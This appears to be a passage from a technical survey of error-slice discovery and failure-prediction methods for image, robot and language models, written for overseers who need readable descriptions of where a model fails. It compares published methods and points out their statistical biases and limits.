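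*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which also uses the model's own representation but first compresses it to two dimensions, because clustering is usually easier in few dimensions. PlaneSpot handles one class at a time and adds the model's confidence in the correct answer as a third coordinate, multiplied by a weight the user chooses. It then clusters the points and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. By this measure, night and rain would score 96 (40% × 240), ahead of rain (68), night (58) and the wet-lens rule (43).

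A person can look at the map and at the images in each cluster. Plumb and colleagues found that several known failures were visible on such maps, but often as a small or oddly shaped patch that standard clustering software would probably miss. The software can also merge two different failures into one cluster. In the tests by Plumb and colleagues, this merging explained a large part of what PlaneSpot and three other methods missed. A merged cluster may have no good name, even though each failure in it has one.

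### Grouping errors by their cause

Two images can look alike but be misclassified for different reasons. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) therefore call a group coherent if the model got its members "wrong for the same reason", meaning that the same training examples influenced its predictions. A training example's influence on a test case is the estimated change in the test case's loss from retraining the model without that example.

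A list of influences has one entry per training example, which is too long to cluster. Their method, InfEmbed, compresses it to about 100 numbers and applies k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each case with its nearest cluster centre. If it uses only the last layer of the model, the similarity of two cases comes down to a simple product:

similarity = (error of case 1 · error of case 2) × (representation of case 1 · representation of case 2)

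The dots stand for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The "error" is the correct answer minus the predicted probabilities. Suppose the model gave "pedestrian" a probability of 10% in two images that each show one. Both errors are (0.9, −0.9), and their product is 1.62. If the model had instead given "pedestrian" 95% in the second image, that image's error would be (0.05, −0.05) and the product would be 0.09. The similarity of two images with the same content is therefore 18 times lower if the model got one of them right.

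The method outputs examples, their correct and predicted labels, and the training examples that did the most harm. One ImageNet group mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks, and the harmful training images suggest why. They all contained a clock hand, which the model apparently confuses with a snake. This is useful to an engineer, but the method needs the model's gradients and training data, which an outside overseer rarely has.

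### Measuring coherence directly

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, objected that earlier methods had no direct measure of coherence to optimise. They link each case to its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding space. The manifold compactness of a group is the average number of those ten neighbours that are also in the group, so it runs from 0 to 10. Their method, MCSD, then looks for the group with the highest value of:

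total loss in the group + λ × number of links inside the group

The user chooses λ and caps the size of the group. The cap greatly affects how bad the failure appears. A model that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities was 76% accurate on blond people overall. In the group that MCSD found, its accuracy was 19% with a cap of 1% of the images, 34% with a cap of 5% and 68% with a cap of 30%. A report of a group's error rate should therefore include the group's size.

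Because MCSD uses only the loss, it also works for models that locate objects in an image, which Domino and PlaneSpot can't handle. Yu and colleagues tried it on a detector for driving scenes. In the group where the detector did worst on pedestrians, all the sampled images were taken at night. The detector's average precision, a standard score for such models, was 53.8% on that group and 71.4% overall. MCSD returned only the images, and the researchers identified night as the common feature.

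The main comparison uses 886 cases from dcbench, a public collection of image classifiers with failures that researchers planted through the training data. A method's score is the share of images from the planted failure among the ten it places most firmly in its group.

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
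| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD beats Domino by about 9 to 11 points in each column. PlaneSpot's last place is less informative, because it did best in its own developers' tests and was designed to use the model's own representation, whereas Yu and colleagues ran these experiments on CLIP embeddings. The comparison also leaves out InfEmbed. Wang and colleagues report that InfEmbed scored 65% and Domino 40% on dcbench for rare subclasses in everyday photographs, but Domino scores 52.5% in the table, which suggests that the two test set-ups differ too much to rank InfEmbed against MCSD.

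### Grouping text

MCSD and InfEmbed also work on text, but 50 sentences take much longer to review than 50 pictures. Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe how one group of online comments differed from the rest. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues) instead uses a fixed list of 38 features, including sentence length, negation, passive voice and mentions of religion. After the grouping step, software tests which features are significantly more common in each group. The resulting list is easy to read, but it omits any cause that isn't among the 38 features.

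Hua and colleagues' grouping method, Edisa, is a mixture model like Domino's. It replaces the correct answer with the gap between that answer and the predicted probabilities, and adds the probabilities themselves. The user must set three weights and an accuracy below which a group counts as a failure, but Hua and colleagues found Edisa easier to tune than Domino because a wider range of settings worked. Edisa can also assign a new sentence to a group without knowing the correct answer, by adding up the fit over all possible answers, so an overseer could use Edisa itself to flag new cases.

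In one of their examples, a model that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical wrongly accepted several with faulty superlatives, such as "the most kind answer". An overseer can check whether a sentence contains a superlative, but not whether it uses one wrongly, which is what the model was supposed to determine.

### Why a cluster looks worse than its name

Many of these methods have a built-in bias, which Plumb and colleagues explain with zebras. Suppose a model is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that is rewarded for returning errors can select the other 10% and leave out the images the model got right. A person who sees a cluster of zebras with people and an accuracy of 0% concludes that the model always fails on such images. That conclusion is wrong because the cluster doesn't contain all the images of zebras with people, or a fair sample of them.

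The same thing can happen with the road cameras. Of the 600 rainy night images, 210 show a pedestrian, and the model misses 150 of these and raises 90 false alarms on the other 390. With a high γ, Domino could put the 150 missed pedestrians in their own group, with an error rate of 100%. A good name for the group would be "a pedestrian on a rainy night", but the model misses only 71% (150 / 210) of the pedestrians that name covers. And an overseer who doesn't yet know whether there is a pedestrian can only apply "rainy night", for which the error rate is 40% (240 / 600).

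InfEmbed's results on news stories look like an extreme case. The model sorted 7,600 stories by topic and made 475 errors. Wang and colleagues found nine clusters with an accuracy of 10% or less. Together these held 452 stories with an overall accuracy of 3%, so they contained about 438 of the errors, or 92%, and only about 14 correct answers. In one cluster, the model had labelled all 45 business stories "world", and it may well have done so because they named a country. But the cluster's 0% accuracy is no evidence that the model usually fails on such stories, because any it got right would be in other clusters.

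This bias is hard to remove by changing the settings. A lower γ in Domino, or a lower weight on confidence in PlaneSpot, lets more correct answers into a cluster, but then the cluster may no longer stand out as a failure.

It is better to find a group and measure the model's accuracy on it in separate steps. Yu and colleagues train a small classifier to recognise a group's members from their embeddings alone, then measure the model on new images that the classifier selects. The classifier doesn't receive the model's results as input, so it can't use them to exclude images the model got right. In the blond-hair test, the model's accuracy was 33.8% on a group that appeared to consist of blond men. Its accuracy was 37.8% on the worst group defined by recorded attributes, presumably all blond men, so the measurement exaggerated the failure only slightly here.

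That still measures the cluster the software found, not the description people give it. Plumb and colleagues suggest asking people to write down what a cluster seems to show, such as "zebras outside", and then testing the model on a new sample of images that fit the phrase.

### Writing the description first

GH-ESD, the method from Zhang et al., avoids the bias by reversing the two steps. It starts with sentences describing where the model might fail, then finds the cases that match them, both those the model got right and those it got wrong.

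The sentences come from two sources. First, a language model lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night", based on a short description of the task. Second, an image-reading model describes parts of sample images, and the language model turns recurring details into more sentences. The image-reading model then answers "yes" or "no" to whether each object fits each sentence. The match score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

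GH-ESD keeps a sentence if errors become more frequent as cases match it more strongly. It sorts the cases with a match score above 0.5, fits a line to each of many overlapping stretches, and requires the steepest line to have a slope above 0.2. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed this test, but "very distant cars" failed, though it sounds at least as plausible. A chance pattern can easily pass because only the steepest of many short stretches has to meet the threshold, but a stricter version with a significance test did about equally well.

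Zhang et al. tested GH-ESD on 21 kinds of object-detection failure that three researchers had defined from the real errors of several detectors. On average, 73% of the ten best matches for a failure were examples of that failure, compared with 63% for HiBug2, the tagging method by Chen and colleagues, and 28% for FACTS, a clustering method for whole images that Zhang et al. had to adapt. When GH-ESD and HiBug2 used the same language model, their results for the five best matches were almost equal (78% and 77%). GH-ESD scored 80.5% on 21 failures in segmentation, where a model has to outline each object, but no other method was tested on these.

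The length of the output may matter more to an overseer than these scores. GH-ESD produced 102 sentences, 74% of which corresponded to a real failure, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, 36% of which did. However, the judge was the same language model that wrote GH-ESD's sentences, so it could have favoured them.

An overseer also can't match new cases quite as the researchers did, because the researchers knew the position of every object, including those the detector had missed. In use, a missed bicycle has no box around it, so the overseer can only check whether the whole image contains a bicycle that fits the sentence. When Zhang et al. worked with whole images, the share of correct matches for "faces partially hidden by objects" fell from 80% to 60%.

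| Method | What makes a group coherent | Main settings | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Similar meaning, same correct answer, same model answer | γ, number of groups, candidate phrases | Phrases and images |
| Spotlight | One area of the model's last layer | Minimum size | Examples or frequent words |
| PlaneSpot | Closeness on a map, similar confidence | Weight on confidence | Images and the map |
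| InfEmbed | Influence from the same training data | Number of groups, or a minimum size and maximum accuracy | Examples and harmful training data |
| MCSD | Many nearest neighbours inside the group | λ, size cap, number of neighbours | Examples |
| Edisa | Similar text, error and confidence | Three weights, number of groups, accuracy threshold | Linguistic features |
| GH-ESD | A match with one sentence | Minimum match score and slope | The sentence |

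Like tagging, writing the description first can miss failures that nobody thought to list, which might have included those on Spanish reviews. In the detection test, sentences written from general knowledge scored 62% on their own and sentences drawn from the images scored only 21%, but together they reached 73%, so the images added failures missing from the language model's general-knowledge sentences. Clusters could also reveal such failures. An overseer could read a cluster, write a sentence describing it, and then count the errors among all the cases that match the sentence, ignoring the cluster's own error rate.

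## Describing failures through learned concepts and the model's internal features

The rule "night and rain" describes where the road-camera model fails, but not why. If the cause is glare from wet surfaces, the model may also fail on wet roads on nights without rain, which the rule doesn't cover. Clustering images by appearance doesn't identify the cause either, so several methods from 2026 look for it in the model's intermediate computations.

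### Concept bottlenecks

This is easiest with a concept bottleneck model, because its answer depends only on the concepts it has predicted, such as "medium size" or "black bill". A person can overwrite a concept and see how the answer changes. Konforti and colleagues build CB-SLICE on this property. It takes the cases that the model got wrong and works in three steps:

1. For each concept, the software sets the prediction to "absent" and to "present" and measures how far the answer's probabilities move. It weights each change by the probability that the model gave to that value, and keeps the ten most influential concepts per class.
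2. It groups the errors by the model's scores for these concepts, favouring groups that share both the true concepts and the mistakes about them.
3. It names each group after the concepts that most affect which group a case falls into, and marks whether the model predicted each one correctly.

Step 1 gives less weight to correcting confident mistakes. If the model is 95% sure that a small bird is medium-sized, the correction gets a weight of only 5%, compared with 40% if the model is 60% sure.

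The marks in step 3 separate two causes of failure. One test model had to add two handwritten digits. In one group, it misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In another, it read both 1s correctly but still got the sum wrong, because 90% of the pairs of 1s in the data were red and these were not. Adding more varied 3s to the data might fix the misreading, but only adding more uncoloured pairs of 1s would help with the second error.

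A test on bird pictures shows how concepts can refine the description of a failure. The model sometimes misclassified landbirds as waterbirds when the background was water, but it got about 80% of such pictures right, so the background alone doesn't explain the errors. In the group that CB-SLICE found, the model had also misclassified the birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds.

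Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known failing groups. With one way of training the bottleneck, 83% to 100% of the ten images that the method placed most firmly in the matching group belonged to the known group. The best other method on each dataset reached 50% to 86%. They don't report how often correcting the named concepts would have corrected the model's answer, although this is easy to check with a bottleneck model.

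The bottleneck models were also less accurate than an ordinary network on most of the failing groups. The ordinary network classified 75% of waterbirds on land correctly, while the two bottleneck models classified 64% and 48% correctly. For cats outdoors, the ordinary network scored 68% and the bottleneck models 38% and 56%. Anyone who trains a bottleneck model only to explain an ordinary network may therefore describe failures that the ordinary network doesn't have.

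### Sparse autoencoders

Most models have no layer of named concepts. Their activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on, mix many pieces of information in every number. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few items from a much longer list of features. Its training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total feature activation

The first term keeps the information, and the second pushes most features to zero on any given input. People or software name the features afterwards, usually based on the inputs that activate them most.

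Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, use these features to predict when CLIP and similar models will misclassify an image. They average the features over the image, keep the 300 strongest of 49,152, and pass them to a small network. The network predicts either a correct classification or one of three kinds of error, depending on whether the image is ordinary, corrupted, or altered by an attacker. They first train the autoencoder only to reconstruct activations, then train the network on its fixed features, and finally train both together, so the features change to separate failures from successes.

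On three standard image datasets, FailSAE predicted errors with an AUC of 0.94, 0.86 and 0.81. SuperMentor, a black-box network that predicts errors from the image, scored 0.92, 0.81 and 0.78. Without its last training stage, FailSAE scored only 0.82, 0.73 and 0.70, below SuperMentor on all three. Its advantage therefore comes more from training the features on failures than from their sparsity. The test errors came from a mix of corruptions and attacks similar to the mix that produced the training errors, so new kinds of error could be harder to predict.

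Although the features are called concepts, many are hard to interpret. Human reviewers looked at the ten images that most activated each of the 2,458 strongest features and found a consistent object class, such as monarch butterflies, for only 25.5% of the features. The share was 18.6% for an autoencoder with no failure training.

Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to vaguer features replacing those tied to one class. Among the 1,000 features most often active, 703 were class-specific when CLIP was right and 586 when it got ordinary images wrong. This explanation comes close to restating that CLIP didn't recognise the object, and an overseer can't use it to work out which kinds of image to look out for.

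### Robot failures

A robot can take hundreds of steps to fail, which leaves time to watch its model's internal features change. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called MIND to do this for models that turn a camera image and an instruction into arm movements.

MIND starts from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", which the simulator marks as true or false in every frame. A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true in at least 90% of the frames where the feature is active and the feature is active in at least 5% of the frames where the concept is true. The feature must then meet both thresholds on attempts not used for naming. For a model called OpenVLA, these attempts included a task that was new to MIND. Some features kept their names on that task,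 but no single neuron or random direction qualified for one.

A monitor records whether each named feature is active, how much of the recent past it has been active, and how often it switches on or off. It adds these measurements using fixed weights, so the software can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to any alarm. In one failed attempt, the features for closing the gripper activated repeatedly, but none for "bowl grasped" ever did. A language model turned this record into a note that the robot had decided to close the gripper five times without lasting effect.

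Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, asked whether such warnings come early enough. They ran OpenVLA on 500 attempts at household tasks, about half of which failed. For failed attempts held out from training, they reset the simulator to various moments and let the robot continue several times from each. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which these continuations almost never succeeded. With a strict threshold, the predictor warned before that point in 33% of failures and raised false alarms in 14% of successes. With a loose threshold, these figures were 88% and 64%.

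Both studies, like FailSAE, compared the features with the raw activations that they came from:

| Study | Test | AUC, sparse features | AUC, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailSAE | CLIP on ImageNet photographs | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| MIND | OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| MIND | π0.5, simulated | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| MIND | π0.5, physical robot, stove task | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Rogers and colleagues | OpenVLA, household tasks | 0.81 | 0.80 |

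Outside FailSAE, the features predict failure about as well as the raw activations, so their main benefit is that people can read them. On the simulated π0.5, however, MIND had a lower false alarm rate (3% instead of 6%), and its typical alarm came sooner after the failure began (10 steps instead of 25). On the physical robot, both monitors' results were consistent with guessing.

The explanations did much worse than the alarms. MIND's notes gave the right failure type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the phases that distinguish one failure from another.

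The 5% limit may be another weakness. A feature can be named "bowl grasped" even if it stays off in most frames where the bowl is grasped, yet in the notes, a concept counts as not represented by the model if its features never come on. On the physical robot, a simple classifier reading the full activations could detect every concept, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that the model lacked the information.

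Rogers and colleagues ranked features by how often the robot failed when they were strongly active. For feature 480, 29 of the 30 attempts with the strongest activation failed. These attempts covered four tasks, and the robot was typically stuck near the object it had to move. Three other features also had 29 failures in 30 attempts, but all of those attempts were at one task, putting two moka pots on a stove. The robot failed that task 88% of the time, so 30 random attempts at it would include about 26 failures, and these three features may simply indicate the task.

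### Changing a feature to see whether the failure changes

A feature that is active before failures may cause them or merely accompany them. One way to find out is to force the feature on or off.

Ahmed and colleagues changed features named for movements. When they held a single OpenVLA feature at a high value, the arm moved in the named direction on at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 motion concepts, up from 25% or less. On π0.5, the feature named for movement in one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The name correctly predicted what the robot was about to do, but using the feature to steer the robot would have sent it the wrong way. Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Rogers and colleagues tried to prevent failures by changing features. Rogers and colleagues describe their features as markers of an outcome, not causes.

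FailSAE's evidence is one image of a truck that CLIP had misclassified as an automobile. Switching off the features associated with "automobile" changed the answer to "truck". Removing support for the wrong answer should make that answer less likely in any case, and FailSAE does not report how often the correct answer replaces it.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran the test on actual failures. They gave GPT-2 small, an old and simple language model, 300 sentences in which one person hands an object to another, and had it supply the recipient's name. It failed on 61. The feature most associated with failure was on average 56 times stronger in those sentences, and its published label was "cryptographic keys". The feature activated almost only when the object was "the keys", which suggests that the model confused door keys with encryption keys and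 lost track of the names.

That explanation failed the test. Removing the feature changed accuracy on the 45 "keys" sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%, when it should have gone up. The feature ranked first in only one of five runs with different random sentences. The 100 features most related to failure predicted it no better than the raw activations did (AUC 0.927 versus 0.929).

The rule "the object is the keys" survived, with an error rate between 75% and 93% in all five runs. In the main run it matched 15% of the sentences and 69% of the errors, a lift of 4.6. An overseer can apply it by reading a sentence. Counting errors by object would have found it without a sparse autoencoder.

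### Whether the names are right

In the usual automatic test of a feature's label, one language model writes the label and another uses it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The label "cryptographic keys" had an average score of 96 out of 100. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that these scores hardly change when the test is repeated. But he could not check them against known correct answers, because his artificial data with known features contain no language. Wrong labels may therefore score well every time, and a label that fits most texts can still mislead an overseer on the task they care about.

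Rogers and colleagues used a similar test for robot videos. A judge model predicted a feature's activity in new clips from its description alone. The average AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the judge got a different feature's description. One description, of an open gripper approaching a moka pot, scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The researchers treat each description as a hypothesis, which seems right.

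Testing one feature at a time can also miss gaps in what that feature detects. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but stays off in arbitrary exceptions where another feature comes on instead. For example, a "rain" feature might stay off for rain on motorways because a separate feature responds to wet motorways.

Many features respond to surface vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference and inserted into the web text a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature. This alone activated 45% to 90% of the features.

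A language model then wrote counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features: non-reasoning text that activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down". The result doesn't rule out that a model represents reasoning across many features at once. But FailSAE and the study by Rogers and colleagues also link features to failure by comparing two sets of cases, and neither tested its feature names with counterexamples.

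Human reviewers were stricter than a language model in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026). The model accepted 286 of 723 candidate features. Three psychologists agreed on 138, including 103 that the model had accepted, so they rejected 64% of the model's choices.

### What an overseer can use

All these methods need access to a model's internals, so an overseer who receives only the model's answers from a vendor can't use them. CB-SLICE also needs concept labels, 112 of them for the birds' features alone. MIND had to fit each autoencoder for OpenVLA on three to four million activation vectors. The methods take much less work when someone has already published an autoencoder for the model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, for example, collected their activations on a laptop in about ten minutes.

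Timing is a harder limit, because a feature can't be computed until the model has started to process the input. FailSAE reads CLIP's second-to-last layer, when CLIP has almost finished, so an overseer could use it like a confidence score but not to decide which images to withhold from CLIP. A robot's overseer has more time and can stop the arm partway through a task, if the alarm comes while the failure can still be prevented.

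To act before the model runs, an overseer has to translate the feature into something visible in the input. If a feature of the road-camera model suggested that glare was the problem, the overseer could tag the 10,000 images for wet, reflective surfaces and measure the error rate on nights when the road is wet but no rain is falling. A high error rate there would justify widening the rule, even if the feature's name later turned out to be wrong.

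## Describing what a language model is bad at

An overseer can describe every road-camera image by the hour, the weather and the state of the road surface. No such list of attributes fits all the tasks people give a general-purpose language model, which include editing essays, summarising contracts and solving equations. Descriptions of the model's failures therefore usually name a topic or a skill, such as "geometry problems that need trigonometry". Another language model can write these descriptions because it can read both the tasks and their solutions. However, deciding whether a task needs a given skill takes judgement, and sometimes nobody can tell without solving the task.

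### Contrasting failures with successes

The simplest approach is to show a language model some tasks that the tested model failed and some that it solved, and ask how they differ. Zhong and colleagues introduced TextDiff in 2022 to describe the differences between any two collections of text. Their D5, from 2023, also takes the user's goal into account. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted TextDiff to look for weaknesses. GPT-4o reads 50 failed and 50 solved questions and proposes 20 skills the tested model is weak in. GPT-4o mini then decides which questions in the whole dataset need each skill, and the method keeps the skills whose questions the tested model answered least accurately. *TIDE* (2026), a newer tree-based method, includes almost the same prompt.

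Counting all the matching questions, including those the model got right, guards against the bias that affects clusters of errors. But the proposals come from a sample of only 50 failures, so a weakness behind 2% of the failures has a 36% chance of not appearing in the sample.

QualEval (Murahari et al., 2024) starts from the tasks instead of the failures. A language model lists the skills needed for small batches of questions, merges the lists until about 20 skills remain, and rates how relevant each skill is to each question. QualEval then assigns every question to two skills and reports the skills with the lowest accuracy. The skills aren't divided into subskills, so "calculating areas, volumes, and perimeters" can hide a problem that affects only volumes.

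### Building a tree of skills

EvalTree, Zeng and colleagues' own method, arranges skills from broad to narrow and lets the results determine how specific each description should be. It works in six steps:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase for the skill that the solution needs, leaving out the details of the question.
2. An embedding model turns each phrase into an embedding. Because it reads the phrase and not the question, two questions about different things can lie close together if they need the same skill.
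3. The software divides the questions into between two and ten clusters, choosing the number that separates them best. It then divides each cluster in the same way, down to single questions.
4. Working upwards from the single questions, GPT-4o mini summarises the phrases in each group into one broader phrase.
5. For each group, called a node, a binomial test checks whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold that the user sets.
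6. The software goes down from the top of the tree and extracts the weak nodes.

The binomial test gives the probability that a model whose true accuracy equals the threshold would do this badly by chance. If the threshold is 60%, a node with 10 right answers out of 20 doesn't count as weak, because the probability is about 24%, but a node with 50 right out of 100 does, because the probability is under 3%. EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of nodes it tests.

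In step 6, the software extracts a weak node only if each of its parts with at least 20 questions is also weak. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic operations, the software won't list "algebra". It will check the narrower topics within algebra and may find that the model is weak at abstract algebra.

Zeng and colleagues give an example, now only of historical interest, for GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, it correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of questions that required using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

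The software builds the tree without using the tested model's results, so a node includes the questions that the model got right. The same tree works for the next model too. But each question has only one place in the tree, so a question that needs both trigonometry and counting counts toward the results for only one of them.

Ordinary embeddings also don't record that one prompt is a special case of another. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) represents prompts as boxes to capture this. On a measure of how consistently a model scores on similar prompts, boxes beat a random baseline by 18.0% for GPT-4, compared with 6.2% for ordinary embeddings. For Falcon 40B, boxes beat the baseline by 7.9%, less than the 11.1% for ordinary embeddings.

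### Testing the descriptions

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with TextDiff and QualEval in three ways, although they had to rebuild QualEval themselves because its code wasn't public.

The EvalTree paper first tests whether the model does badly on new questions that match the descriptions of its weaknesses. It uses 4,000 MATH questions to find weaknesses and another 1,000 to test them, with GPT-4o mini deciding which questions match. Of the methods compared, EvalTree consistently found the weaknesses on which the model's accuracy was lowest.

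Some of the individual descriptions were poor. The tested model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 48.7% of the test questions correctly overall. TextDiff's ten weaknesses included matrices and determinants, on which the model did better than that, at 60%. QualEval listed "employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies", on which accuracy was 48.9%. EvalTree listed polynomial equations with complex roots (16.7%), but also numeral systems (46.5%), on which the model did only slightly worse than it did overall. Some of these groups may be very small, since 60% could be three questions out of five and 16.7% could be one out of six.

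The second test used planted weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues wrote down ten weak skills and simulated a model that had them:

chance of a right answer = 0.7 × d^m

Here m is the number of weak skills a question needs, and d sets how severe the weaknesses are. With d at 0.2, the simulated model gets 70% of questions right when they need no weak skills, 14% when they need one, and 2.8% when they need two. The table shows how well ten descriptions from each method recovered the planted skills on MATH at this setting.

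| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision is the share of questions matching a description that need a planted weak skill, averaged over descriptions. Recall is the share of questions needing a planted skill that match at least one description, averaged over skills. QualEval had near-perfect recall but low precision, which suggests that its descriptions were broad enough to cover most of the benchmark. An overseer who followed them would have to check almost everything.

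The test favours all three methods in one respect, because it assumes that a model's weaknesses correspond to skills people can name, and a real model's failures might not.

In the third test, Zeng and colleagues used the descriptions to generate 128 training questions. Training on them raised Llama's accuracy on MATH from 48.7% to 52.4%, 2.5 times the gain from training on general mathematics questions. On a benchmark of data science code, another model improved from 29.2% to 36.9%. These gains matter more to engineers than to overseers, but they are some evidence that the descriptions identify real weaknesses.

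An overseer mostly needs to know whether a weakness found on one benchmark also appears in questions from elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from the MATH benchmark and sorted questions from a second benchmark, CollegeMath, into it. At each branch, they assigned each question to the cluster whose centre was closest to the embedding of the question's skill. They report that, for the three models they tried, accuracy on the questions in weak nodes generally fell as they lowered the threshold for calling a node weak. They show this only as curves, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was.

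This test resembles real use because an overseer with a new question has no correct solution to work from. CollegeMath has no worked solutions either, so GPT-4o mini wrote its own and named the skills from those. Some of its solutions were probably wrong, so the result suggests that an imperfect solution may be enough to place a question in the tree. Placing questions by hand would be harder. For example, one of EvalTree's descriptions in the planted test concerned polynomials that need Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its roots, and someone who can recognise such a question can probably also solve it.

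### Searching for new failures

All three methods can find only weaknesses that an existing dataset tests. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, have a language model write new questions instead. The search starts from questions that the tested model got wrong and mixes two kinds of step. A broad step asks for a question on a topic unlike those covered so far, and a local step varies an earlier question, for example by replacing a name. To choose which earlier question to build on, the software computes:

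score = failure rate of its follow-up questions + β × √(log(visits to its parent) / visits to it)

The first part favours questions that have led to many failures, and the second favours questions that the software has rarely tried. The model that writes the questions can search the web and run Python code to check its reference answers.

The software then clusters the failures, using embeddings of both the question and a short account of the error, so two chemistry questions can end up in different groups if the tested model made different mistakes on them. To describe a group, a language model reads a few typical failures and some from the group's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. The pairs help it identify which questions the failure covers and which it doesn't.

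GPT-3.5, from 2023, failed 75% of the questions that GPT-5.2 wrote, and its failures formed 16 groups. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, failed 29% of its own questions, and those failures formed five groups. One group concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of the spectra that chemists use to study molecules with unpaired electrons.

The search looks for questions that the model will fail, so these percentages are not base error rates. They also depend on which model writes the questions. When Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, wrote them, GPT-5.2 failed 46% and its failures formed ten groups. Faulty questions may explain some failures. Five annotators checked a sample and judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. If the other 6.4% all counted as failures, they would make up more than a fifth of GPT-5.2's 29% failure rate.

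Huang and colleagues print two of the descriptions in full. The first is about database design, where the model stores an author's name in two places although the task is to avoid such duplication. The second is about multi-step arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, where an error in one step, such as shifting the digits one place too far, makes the final result wrong. An overseer can recognise a request for 32-bit arithmetic before the model answers, but the rest of that description helps only with checking the answer.

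The annotators rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. But they compared each description with failures from its own group, so the ratings don't measure how often the model fails on new questions that match the description. For the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of the cases fitted no group, so no description covers them.

### Comparing models

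An overseer approving an upgrade or choosing between two models needs to know where the models differ. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two models word by word on about 80 million words of text. It represents each word by an embedding of its context and the probability each model gave it. The embedding's 768 numbers would outweigh the two probabilities, so the method scales the probabilities up until they make up 70% of the total magnitude.

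A sparse autoencoder then breaks these lists into 3,000 features. The software keeps a feature only if, on the words that activate it most, the two models' probabilities differ by a median of more than 0.1 or by a factor of about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels each remaining group of words and checks the label in a second round, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B predicted the text about equally well overall, with perplexities of 9.86 and 9.80 (lower is better). Tjuatja and Neubig still found differences in formatting and sentence structure between closely matched models. Larger models were better than smaller ones at archaic spelling and dialect.

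The evidence for the method comes mostly from the researchers' own reading of the groups. Predicting the next word well is also different from answering correctly. In addition, an overseer may not have access to a commercial model's probabilities.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which of 18 models fail them rather than by topic. Predicting failures across models from such patterns gave an AUC of 0.88. This could give early warning about a new model, but people still have to work out what the tasks in a group have in common.

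### Measuring what a task demands

A list of weak skills doesn't distinguish between easy and hard tasks that need the same skill. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each task on 18 scales from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o used rubrics with examples for each level to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

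The researchers then measured a model's ability on each scale. They took the questions on which no other demand was rated higher than the one being measured, plotted the share the model answered correctly at each level, and fitted a curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B's ability was 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Adding more hard questions would lower the model's average score but should leave its measured ability about the same.

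The model will probably fail wherever a task's demand exceeds its ability, and this describes the error region. For example, if a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and a task demands 4, an overseer can expect, before running the model, that it will fail, even if it is strong in everything else the task needs.

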